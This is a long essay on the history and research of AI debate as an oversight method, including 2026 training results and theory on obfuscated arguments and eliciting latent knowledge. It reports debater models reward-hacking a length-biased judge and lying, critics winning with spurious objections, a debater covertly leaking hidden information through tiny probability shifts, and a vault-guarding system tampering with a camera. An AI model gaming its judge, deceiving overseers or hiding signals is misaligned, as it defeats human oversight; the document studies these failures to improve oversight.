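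Bob also hacked the judge. In early runs, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a commentary on their own research, that accuracy collapsed during training in these runs. Limiting Bob to 150 words prevented the collapse, but it may also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, he used capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against Alice. Telling him to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference because he earned nothing by agreeing.

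Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this behaviour. Users will only see Alice's first answer, so Bob may lie as long as his attacks push her towards correct solutions. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. The 2018 proposal had a more ambitious goal, which was for training to lead both debaters to tell the truth.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for being right. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as correct or incorrect when that was his only task, but he improved very slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. This suggests that the judge was limiting the method. The researchers attribute the slow improvement to noisy verdicts or a judge that was hard to persuade.

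Further rounds of argument helped only when the judge was weak. With the normal judge, letting Alice reply to Bob did not improve her accuracy. When the judge's step-by-step reasoning was turned off and its visible response was limited to fewer than 50 words, her reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level she reached with the normal judge.

Other training results from 2026 are less favourable. Kenton and colleagues describe a study by Wells and others in which the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so the judge got worse as training went on. They point out that the study used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve before training, and they think this is why Wells and others limited the length of the model's reasoning.

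It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training in 2026 by generating many responses with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and favouring those the judge scored highest for each side. It generated up to 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per problem. On programming problems, selecting the solutions with the highest scores lowered accuracy when there was no critic, and adding a critic reversed this effect. But selecting the most damaging critiques worked no better than using ordinary ones. On formal mathematical proofs, adding a reply to the critic lowered accuracy.

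Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia's main tests covered only 28 problems and put much less pressure on the proposer than full training does. Arcadia raises the possibility that a fixed critic is good enough until the proposer learns to exploit its blind spots.

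All these training experiments used tasks with checkable answers. Nobody has yet shown that debate has the same stabilising effect on tasks such as open-ended research. Researchers most need debate for those tasks, but a judge may also find it harder there to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one.

### Which experiments had to wait

The earlier work wasn't futile, even though earlier models were weak. On the narrow question of whether opposing arguments can inform a judge, Michael and colleagues showed a benefit with human debaters a few months before Khan's team showed one with models. Michael's team also introduced consultancy as a baseline, which later studies of model debaters adopted.

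Experiments on training did have to wait for models that could learn from far more debates than people could hold. Alice's impersonations and Bob's bluster became common because they earned rewards over many rounds of training. Human debaters might have thought of the same tricks, but they couldn't have shown how quickly training would favour them, or whether Alice's solutions would keep improving despite them.

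GPT-3 would probably not have been good enough for a useful test of debate. Anthropic's researchers were still struggling to get coherent debates from later models, so a failed GPT-3 debate in 2021 would most likely have shown only that GPT-3 argued badly. OpenAI could have run a more limited test without language, by replacing the search program in the 2018 digit experiment with small networks that learned by playing and testing whether they learned to exploit a fixed judge. This could have given an early warning about judge hacking, though a game of revealing pixels has no equivalent of Bob's long critiques or capital letters.

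Capable models have also brought back the work of designing debate rules, which the OpenAI team did in 2019 and 2020 and then gave up. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect models to do the judging, because people can't read millions of words for every training example, and they want people to design the rules and audit the results. The OpenAI team's debates already had strict length limits, but rules tested on people would not necessarily have worked on model judges. Bob's long critiques worked because a particular model was biased toward length, and a human judge with ten minutes to decide might have reacted differently.

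The later successes are also little evidence of whether debate was a better choice than its rivals. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other methods of oversight. Kenton and colleagues did try two alternatives: showing the judge two solutions side by side, and making Alice number her steps. Both did worse than the ordinary single-model training, and neither resembles the methods Barnes and Christiano turned to in 2020.

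If the OpenAI team had continued only to be ready for capable models, it would have waited about three years for debaters that could argue about a short story, and more than five years for evidence that training debaters to win can keep a model's answers from getting worse.

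## Whether the worry about obfuscated arguments has held up

None of the 2026 training experiments was designed to test whether a model can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Most of what researchers have learned about that problem since 2020 comes from complexity theory. Theorists have designed debates that an honest debater can win despite obfuscation, but only by restricting the kind of argument they may use. Barnes thinks the original difficulty remains.

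### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to make the honest debater's job feasible with a version they call doubly-efficient debate. The 2018 theorems had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In the new version, the honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to work out the answer, and the judge needs far less. The honest debater must still win against a dishonest one with unlimited power.

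Their simplest protocol repeatedly halves the stretch of computation in dispute. Suppose working out an answer takes about a million small steps, some of which call for a human judgement. Alice claims the answer is yes. She writes down the state of the computation at the halfway point, meaning everything in memory. Bob says which half contains her mistake. Alice then writes down the state at the midpoint of that half, and they continue until, after 20 rounds, only one step is left. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

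Bob can run the computation himself, so he doesn't have to guess which half contains Alice's mistake. If he starts where Alice started and reaches the midpoint state she wrote down, her mistake comes later; otherwise, it comes earlier. For a computation that takes T steps and uses memory S, the honest debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T and the judge's to S log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. With cross-examination, Alice writes out every step and Bob points to a wrong one, so the judge doesn't have to read a whole memory state.

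Brown-Cohen and colleagues also covered judgements that vary from person to person. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice might say there is a 75% chance that a person would call a study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice loses if the share who call it flawed is too far from 75%.

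The sample is large, though its size doesn't depend on the length of the review. If a one-point error in these probabilities can shift the probability of the final answer by up to one point, settling one objection takes about 20 million answers, using the constants in the proof. A more careful analysis would presumably lower that number.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring an argument that somebody could write out in full and people could check line by line. Barnes and Christiano had already reached the same limit in 2020. A model defending a large piece of software, for instance, would have to explain why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer every possible criticism in advance. The original game was attractive because the model would only have to explain the part under attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore still listed obfuscation as an open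 problem, asking whether an honest debater could have an efficient strategy even when nobody can write out the full argument.

The question was still open in April 2025, when *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) listed obfuscated arguments among debate's remaining problems. A month later, UK AISI published its sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One part of the case requires debate to give nearly the same answers as the slower process it is meant to speed up. UK AISI named obfuscated arguments as the main way this could fail, because a real debate might miss a flaw that expanding the whole debate would expose. It wanted a mathematical proof that the chosen protocol works, and was optimistic that a forthcoming protocol, prover-estimator debate, could avoid the problem.

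### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version of that protocol, which first appeared in 2025. In earlier debates, Bob had to say which of Alice's claims was false. Here he only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

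1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice earns a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into a few subclaims, with a rule for combining them into an answer.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
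4. A computer draws truth values for the subclaims from Bob's probabilities and applies Alice's rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim. Bob's probability for it becomes the new estimate in dispute, and they return to step 2. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the computer's draw.

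The formal-logic argument that beat the honest debater in 2020 shows how this helps. Alice defends a false conclusion F with two claims that would together prove it. In every such split, exactly one of the two claims is false, and Bob used to have to guess which.

Now Bob starts by giving F a 0% chance of being true, since both debaters know that it is false. After the first split, he says that exactly one of the two claims is false and gives each a 50% chance of being true. This agrees with his 0% for F, so Alice gains nothing. She picks one of the claims and splits it. Bob gives each part a 75% chance, then 87.5% in the next round, and 1,023 in 1,024 after ten rounds. These are the right odds for someone who doesn't know where the flaw is. Alice doesn't know either, so she can't predict the direction of his errors, and on average she gains nothing.

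Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists for every strategy Alice might use. They start with a Bob who gives every combination of truth values the same probability. Whenever Alice could, on average, tell his estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates to remove her advantage. They show the process ends after a limited number of adjustments, so the finished Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice. But nobody could carry out the adjustments, because each one requires knowing the true answers, so training would still have to find this Bob.

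### Arguments that survive mistakes

Bob can cast the same kind of doubt on an honest argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 90 claims, all of them true, and would fail if any one were false. Bob says there is a 64% chance that exactly one is false, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He is badly wrong about the conclusion, but he has given each claim a 99.3% chance of being true. Alice knows that every claim is true, but whichever one she picks, she can only show that Bob was off by 0.7 percentage points.

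To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. Take the correct truth values of the subclaims and introduce random errors, in any pattern, so that each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means that small errors in the subclaims have a small effect on the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is that more than half of 90 studies find a drug effective, and 60 of them do. Overturning the conclusion takes at least 15 errors among the 60. Picking 15 at random makes each of the 60 studies wrong with probability 1/4 and always changes the conclusion, so ρ is 4. In the chain of 90 claims, a single error is enough. Picking it at random makes each claim wrong with probability 1/90, so ρ is 90.

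Stability limits how small Bob can make each error when he spreads a lie across subclaims. Suppose ρ is 4, the debate has two rounds of splitting, and Bob gives a true claim a 36% chance, which is 64 points too low. To stay consistent, he must be at least 16 points off on some subclaim, and then at least 4 points off on some part of that subclaim. Alice follows the largest error each time, and the human judgement at the end exposes it. The stakes rise fourfold from one round to the next, so Bob loses four times as much on the final 4-point error as he gained from his false first estimate.

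Brown-Cohen and colleagues think stability is a natural requirement when people's judgements are imprecise. They argue that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many rough judgements all being exactly right. This is reasonable for a review of drug trials, but it fits less well with the example that opens the 2023 paper, a legal contract in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. Whether a contract is sound may depend on every clause. Asking several people about each clause doesn't help much, because it corrects the raters' mistakes but the conclusion still depends just as much on every clause.

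### The two theorems

A debate protocol has completeness if a debater with a correct answer can win, and soundness if a debater with a wrong answer can't reliably win. The theorem on completeness makes two assumptions. On all but a small fraction γ of questions, Alice has to know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up. On all but a fraction γ, the splits she uses also have to be ρ-stable at every point in the debate. She then has an honest strategy that, on all but a fraction 2γ of questions, gives her an expected payoff of at least

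1 / ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of rounds of splitting. This holds whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

The theorem on soundness needs neither assumption. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her average payoff to at most

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more work. With ρ at 4 and two rounds of splitting, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64 per debate. If she is wrong on 10% of questions, she earns at most 0.9/64 plus η. Training would therefore favour accuracy if η were well below 0.0016, the difference between 1/64 and 0.9/64.

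Bob's work grows with 1/η², so it increases quickly with a higher ρ or a longer debate. It also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, because Bob has to track every combination of truth values. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is 64 for two parts and an 82-digit number for 90. The theorem is therefore useful only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts, so she couldn't present all 90 drug studies at once.

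The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. It assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. They report no experiments with models.

The proof that UK AISI asked for therefore now exists for stable arguments. In 2025 it was still flawed, because the main theorem in the first preprint relied on an incorrect definition of stability. That definition used conditional probabilities, where the corrected one uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now among the paper's authors.

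### Barnes's reply

Barnes commented on prover-estimator debate in 2025, before the correction. She was very impressed by the technical work and thought it was a big accomplishment to set up the problem in a way that allowed meaningful proofs. But she didn't think the result should change anyone's view very much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts, and she understood the authors to agree. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the title a bit misleading and expected them to change it. They have kept it, though in the abstract of the 2026 version they claim only to mitigate the problem.

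Barnes's main reason was that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem in the December 2020 report was how to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. The new protocol does little to help unstable honest arguments, and Barnes didn't think it solved the examples in that report.

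The debate about RSA-2048, a number nobody has been able to factor, shows what she meant. Prover-estimator debate handles the dishonest argument well, since Bob can spread his doubt over the ranges that supposedly contain no factors. But he can also spread it over the honest debater's proof that the primality test works, because one false step can normally break a proof. Stability doesn't measure the difference Barnes pointed out between the two arguments, which is that mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly tell whether a step in the proof is correct.

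Another participant, apparently Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the UK AISI safety case, thought that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should find the soundness result significant. He asked whether Barnes's doubt was instead that the theorem proves only that a suitable Bob exists. Barnes replied with the point about completeness.

The new protocol is progress since 2020. Unlike a rule that the judge ignore all long arguments, it lets an honest debater win with a long argument that is stable. But Barnes is right about the original problem. Her team's debaters knew the correct answer and had an honest argument for it, and the team wanted rules under which that argument would win. If the argument was unstable, the theorem guarantees at best a margin so small that detecting it could take as much work as checking every step.

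Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, so it rejects both to be safe. For mathematics, they suggest having debaters write proofs that the program Lean can check, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would deal with the proof of the primality test, but not obviously with an argument about icebergs. Such an argument is too informal for Lean and may still depend on every step.

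### What Barnes conceded

Barnes also gave reasons to think obfuscation might be less of a problem than she had feared. She found it "definitely plausible" that her recipe for building an obfuscated argument for any claim doesn't work, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. If the debaters understand a subject well, there might be too few subclaims that neither of them can judge.

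She also said that her honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and that they could have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. If an argument is a single chain of 100 claims, one false claim is enough to make the conclusion false, and a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. If the same 100 claims form ten separate arguments of ten claims each, any one of which would prove the conclusion, then a false conclusion requires at least one false claim in every argument, and a random check has at least a 10% chance of finding one. A physicist who can argue from energy, from forces and from a simple limiting case is in roughly this position, although the team's puzzles may have been too hard to solve in several independent ways.

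Some knowledge has no compact, stable argument behind it. Barnes mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without being shown any translations. The model may be right about what a sentence means because that reading fits a huge amount of text, but have no short way to show it. She thought such cases might be relatively rare.

Barnes's other hope was for a protocol that could recognise when debaters understand a subject well enough to know where an argument's flaw would be if it had one. Judges could then trust some long, unstable arguments. Nobody has proposed such a protocol in detail, and she noted that it still wouldn't cover everything a model knows, since a model may know things that can't be supported by any argument people can follow.

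### How far better rules could go

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether better rules could remove the stability condition. It presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either choose a subclaim for the next round or show that her split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once.

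Bob can find a flaw without knowing where it is, by checking claims at random. Suppose Alice says that 60 of 90 papers support her conclusion, but no more than half do. At least 15 of her 60 claims must be false, so checking one at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing her. Checking ten different claims raises that to more than 95%. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, only one of the 50 claims has to be false, and Bob would have to check 48 of them for the same chance. The rule against sensitive splits forbids this second kind of argument.

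If every split in a debate has sensitivity at most ρ, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d after d rounds. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, that probability is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching the lie. By comparison, a full tree with 90 branches at each of three levels has 729,000 endpoints. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average.

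Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose the best available way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at each level. For any protocol that can only ask for human judgements, with no knowledge of how people reach them, the number of queries needed to find a flawed subclaim with reasonable probability must grow at least as fast as ρ^d. For a chain in which every step must hold, this is no better than searching the whole tree. The need for a stability condition is therefore not specific to one protocol, and Barnes and Christiano were right that changing how debaters choose the next claim would not solve the problem.

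A protocol might avoid the bound, because people's judgements are not arbitrary. Someone who understands mechanics can predict many judgements about it from a few principles. Barnes's hope for a protocol that uses the debaters' understanding seems to depend on this kind of structure, which all the existing theory leaves out.

Stability may also make the second debater unnecessary in some cases. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider computations whose result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. They show that a single untrusted AI can then prove its answer to a judge who asks for a number of human judgements roughly proportional to 1/ε. They see this as an advantage over debate, which needs two equally able systems and an incentive for one of them to be truthful.

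Chen and colleagues also point to a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method of this kind can work for every computation. The obstacle is again a computation whose result depends on every judgement being correct. Chen and colleagues' own method needs a description of the whole computation at the start, while Li and colleagues let Alice choose her subclaims as the debate goes on. Debate is therefore still useful for arguments that nobody can lay out in advance. But the condition that protects debate from obfuscation also helps a rival method that needs no opponent, which is a small problem for the case for debate.

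### Results that leave obfuscation aside

Two other theoretical papers from 2026 might seem to answer the worry. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out every intermediate result of a computation, Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that one. If the computation has s parts, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For an input of a million bits, they say the judge reads around 20 bits in total.

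This is encouraging about the cost of judging, but it assumes that Bob can find the error. In an obfuscated argument with 1,024 claims, he would need only ten bits to name the false one, but he doesn't know which one it is. The theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of limited debaters as an open problem.

In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) examine what a debater can do while still winning. In the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice reports probabilities, she can shift each report slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact unrelated to the question. Small enough shifts barely change her chance of winning. The information she leaks grows with the length of the debate and with the square of the shift, until she has revealed everything she wanted to. In their example, a debater proves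 that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance.

The shifts would have to stay below about 0.04 percentage points under the same sensitivity assumption that led to 20 million answers above, so it could take millions of steps to leak much. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object to a persistent bias over many rounds as well as to a single bad estimate. Neither the weakness nor the remedy affects how hard obfuscated arguments are to refute, and the weakness would remain even if researchers solved the problem from 2020.

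### The missing experiments

Experiments are needed to show how often people and models run into obfuscation in practice, and there has been surprisingly little progress on this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation emerged naturally in empirical work, but they cite the December 2020 report. Nobody seems to have published a direct test since then.

In the 2025 discussion, Irving agreed with Barnes that the field needed more empirical work. He said the later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments, and that this had discouraged people from studying it in detail. He hoped to see more experiments with human participants and to build datasets that probe the problem.

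Barnes wanted experiments with well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted a high standard of success: judges should get the right answer very reliably. Researchers who only want to show that debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, which pushes them towards cheap, shallow ones. Irving had recently made a similar point to Pfau, and thought this high standard set Barnes's experiments apart from some later ones.

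To show with 95% confidence that judges are right more than 99% of the time, a team needs about 300 debates in which the judges make no mistakes. Michael and colleagues ran more sessions than that in their 2023 study, so a small group could run enough debates. But their answer key had too many errors to test for accuracy that high, and their debaters' main advantage over the judges was having read the story. A dataset for testing obfuscation would need an almost perfect answer key and questions that are hard to reason about even when the judge has all the information.

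Weaker models could stand in for the judge, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that these models may follow arguments so poorly that their verdicts are mostly noise. An experimenter might then be unable to tell an obfuscated argument from one that the judge was too weak to follow.

Pfau suggested questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't show which proof the textbook uses. The honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural, as a researcher does when advising a colleague on what to try next. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like for such questions, which makes them a good test of whether stable arguments are usually available.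 The test was still only an idea when he described it.

### What the worry justified in 2020

The mathematical part of the worry was correct. When one mistake can ruin an argument and debaters have no special insight into where it is, the judge can't rely on them to find it without a nearly full search. Barnes and Christiano had described most of this in December 2020, including the exception for arguments that fail only if they contain many mistakes. Later work formally defined this exception and proved how much it helps.

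They also believed that this would happen often in subjects like physics, and nobody knows yet whether they were right. That depends on whether someone who knows the correct answer can usually find a stable argument for it. The direct evidence is still the small set of arguments that Barnes's team wrote and judged itself, and she now doubts that the honest side always argued well.

The worry about obfuscated arguments was strong enough to justify the decision to stop refining the rules. The 2026 lower bound suggests that no new rule for choosing claims would have fixed the physics debates unless the debaters had found more stable arguments or the rules had drawn on the debaters' understanding of physics. The next advances came from theorists, who needed neither human debaters nor language models. The sensitivity measure that Li and colleagues use was already in the mathematical literature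 by 2016, so a theorist could have connected it to debate soon after the December report.

The worry was too weak to justify leaving the physics question untested. The team could have given the same puzzles to trained physicists, asked them to argue from several independent lines of evidence, and seen whether honest debaters still lost. That would have had a better chance than the experiments the team stopped of showing whether obfuscation was a general problem or a result of how a few people had argued.

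## What the stop cost and what it bought

When the human debates ended, Barnes and Christiano turned to a proposal called imitative generalisation. Barnes (2021) described it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, no more than three weeks after the December report. Christiano then moved to a broader problem, eliciting latent knowledge, and Barnes eventually moved to testing what AI models can do. Some of their former colleagues at OpenAI kept working on parts of debate and amplification, using language models.

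### Huskies on snow

Developers can train a model only on questions where people can recognise a good answer. On harder questions, they have to hope that what the model has learned carries over correctly. The model might instead learn to answer as a person would, even when it has the information to give a better answer.

Barnes explains the proposal with dog photos. Suppose one set of photos is correctly labeled by breed, and every husky in it is standing on snow. A second set is unlabeled, and some of its huskies are on grass. A neural network trained on the first set may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky", which works perfectly on the first set but fails on the second. Even a person who knew nothing about breeds would find this rule odd, because breed names normally refer to the dog and not the background.

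Imitative generalisation uses that human sense of what is plausible:

1. A search program proposes written instructions, z, for telling the breeds apart.
2. People judge how plausible the instructions are in themselves.
3. People judge how likely each known label is, given the photo and the instructions.
4. The program looks for the instructions with the highest total score, log P(z) + Σ log P(label | photo, z).
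5. People label the second set of photos with the help of the winning instructions, and a model learns to imitate them.

Models trained to imitate people can make most of the judgements in steps 2 and 3. Each model handles only the kind of example it was trained on, so human judgement determines how to generalise from snow to grass.

Suppose people find "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" 1,000 times as plausible as the white-pixel rule. If both explain the labels equally well, the dog description wins. But if the white-pixel rule made each of 100 labels 10% more likely, the full set of labels would be about 13,800 times as likely under that rule, which is enough to outweigh people's judgement. Human judgement therefore matters mostly when the explanations fit the data about equally well.

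Imitative generalisation was meant to reach the knowledge that Barnes and Christiano thought debate could not justify, such as a model's learned preference for using energy in physics problems. It would go through the training data once and record the lesson in the instructions, so that each debate would not have to go back over the data. Barnes told AXRP that later debates could then end either in a step of reasoning or in a statement about the data from the instructions.

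Instructions that contained everything a large model knows would be far too long for one person to read. Barnes hoped that debate or amplification could help people with this. The new approach would then still have the old problem, since a debate about an enormous text could presumably miss a few well-hidden flaws.

Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words efficiently. In Barnes's example, a blind person labelling the photos from text alone would need instructions for working through each image pixel by pixel. She suggested that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. The blind person could then rely on a part marked "pointy ears" without knowing how it works. But someone has to check that the notes are right, because a snow detector marked "husky" would fit the labelled photos just as well. Instructions could also simply tell people to copy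 a large network's output, which would fit the data perfectly without teaching them anything.

Barnes called the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". In April 2021 she told AXRP that she and Christiano had no version that seemed likely to work, though she thought he was vaguely optimistic that one could be found. She thought the central difficulty was close to that of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A few months after the stop, the two researchers could explain more clearly what debate was missing, but they had no method for supplying it.

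### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 Christiano's new organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published what it called its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted picture looks good to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the picture correctly, the system must in some sense know about the swap, and the problem is how to train it to tell people.

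Developers could add a "reporter" to the system and train it to answer questions about simple cases where people are sure what happened. The reporter might learn to translate the system's knowledge into human terms, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe. Both kinds would answer every training question correctly, but only the first would report tampering that no person could detect. The second would rely on human belief in the same way that the husky classifier relied on snow.

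ARC's method was to propose a training strategy and look for any case, however unlikely, in which it would fail. In one strategy, people used debate or amplification to learn more about the world so that they could label harder examples. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these methods worked as well as anyone could hope. They still found a failure, because training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that people can follow. A model that predicts how a protein folds might take much less compute to train than one that can also produce an explanation.

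They then considered imitative generalisation, which might find the best instructions that the same amount of computing could produce. It would fail if those instructions predicted the camera picture very well but didn't include concepts such as "diamond". People using them would know exactly what the camera was going to show, but not whether the diamond was in the room.

The link from the debate project to this work is well documented. Mark Xu, who co-wrote ARC's report, had taken part in many of the human debates, according to Barnes and Christiano. A footnote in the report lists obfuscated arguments among the obstacles to debate and amplification that Christiano and others had explored. The report says Christiano had come to think the most severe difficulties were the ones that would remain even if all such obstacles disappeared. But debate was only one route to this conclusion. The report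 traces his interest to a fear that training might produce a capable agent with its own goals, which led him first to imitative generalisation.

On eliciting latent knowledge, the stop mainly produced a sharper question. ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The problem became well known, and at least one other group took it up. But EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page written a few years later, still says researchers have no surefire way to understand what their models believe.

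ARC's report kept a role for debate alongside work on that question. If asked to make a powerful AI safe with little preparation, ARC would train many different reporters and take a warning from any of them seriously. It would also push debate and amplification as far as possible to improve human understanding. Irving, who was by then preparing for work on debate at DeepMind, told AXRP in 2022 that he expected a good solution to combine debate with methods for getting a model to report what it knows. In his view, a model that only reported its knowledge honestly might not deceive people in basic ways, but it could not explain a conclusion drawn from 100 terabytes of data. People would still need a way to find the small part of the explanation that matters most.

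### Barnes's move to evaluations

Barnes later led ARC Evals, the ARC group that tested whether AI models had dangerous abilities. According to METR's list of posts, the group announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC, and on 4 December it became METR, an independent non-profit. Between those dates, it published an explanation of responsible scaling policies, under which a developer commits to stronger protections as its models become more capable. Later in December, it was asking the public for tasks to measure how well AI agents work on their own.

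This work may prove more important than anything else either researcher did after 2020, but the evidence that the stop led to it is weak. In April 2021 Barnes told AXRP she wasn't sure what she would do in future, and she didn't mention evaluations as a plan. If she had spent the rest of that year on human debates, she could probably have moved to evaluations at about the same time. The experience might even have helped, since both kinds of work require hard tasks with reliable answers and people paid to attempt them. This is conjecture, and another year on debate might instead have kept her working on it for longer.

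### What stayed at OpenAI

Long Ouyang and William Saunders were soon applying related ideas to language models. Ouyang had been one of the main researchers on the 2019 debates, and Saunders had built the web interface for the later ones.

Ouyang and Christiano worked with Jeff Wu and others on *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, published in September 2021. Its method followed the structure of iterated amplification. A version of GPT-3 summarised short sections of a novel, then summarised those summaries, until it had one summary of the whole book. People could rate the work at each stage without having read the book. The results were sensible, and for about 5% of books they matched the quality of summaries written by people. This was evidence that people can supervise a task piece by piece.

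Saunders and colleagues, again including Ouyang, pursued the other half of the idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (June 2022), training models to write criticisms of summaries. People who read the criticisms noticed flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms. This setup was close to the very short debates, with an answer and a single objection, that Irving had suggested starting with in 2019.

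However, nobody defended the summary against the critic, so the study did not test how a judge handles two models that contradict each other. It also provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a reader can usually check a criticism of a summary against the original text. One of Saunders and colleagues' findings does support Barnes and Christiano's reason for leaving debate, since their measurements suggested that even large models may have information about flaws that they can't, or don't, put into a criticism.

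OpenAI therefore continued to work on some of the ideas behind debate after it ended the human experiments. It developed the parts that its models could already manage and dropped those that needed two skilled opponents and a long exchange.

### How much was lost

The project was small. The December report names two researchers, six people who gave substantial help and four of the contractors. Continuing through 2021 would have taken two years of working time if both researchers had stayed, but one year is more realistic because Christiano left. Debaters cost little compared with the researchers.

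The time lost depends on the research question. Nobody answered whether debate can help a judge who hasn't seen the evidence until the NYU group's 2023 study. A team that started in January 2021 could probably have answered it almost two years sooner, but this estimate assumes that the OpenAI team would have returned to questions about texts, which it had already given up on.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published the tests on obfuscated arguments that Barnes wanted, a delay of nearly six years. The OpenAI team is responsible for only part of that delay, since anyone else could have run the tests.

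Other questions about human judges remained open in 2021, including how to keep them to their instructions. Barnes also wondered whether people who disagree about particular moral questions agree more on what good moral reasoning looks like, or on whom to trust. If they do, she thought, rival groups might feel less need to build advanced AI first. She wanted others to work on these questions, and the answers would have been useful for many methods besides debate.

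The best reason to think the loss was small is that an earlier answer probably wouldn't have changed what Christiano did next. If trained physicists had easily found the hidden flaws in 2021, debate would have looked better, but ARC argued in its report that the harder problem remains even if debate works. If the physicists had failed, that would have confirmed what Christiano already believed. He may not have settled on his December 2021 priorities by January 2021, but much the same point about knowledge that has no step-by-step argument behind it is already in the December 2020 report.

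The best reason to think the loss was large is that later researchers needed the answer more than the OpenAI team did. ARC was looking for problems that would remain even if debate worked, so it could assume that debate worked, but anyone who wants to use debate has to know whether it does. In 2025 Irving and UK AISI were still treating obfuscation as an open problem. A tested set of obfuscated and honest arguments, published in 2021, would have given theorists and experimenters something to work with. It might have led the NYU group to choose questions that depend on reasoning instead of on finding the right passage in a story. Nobody can show that it would have, but an earlier answer was most likely to change how later experiments were designed.

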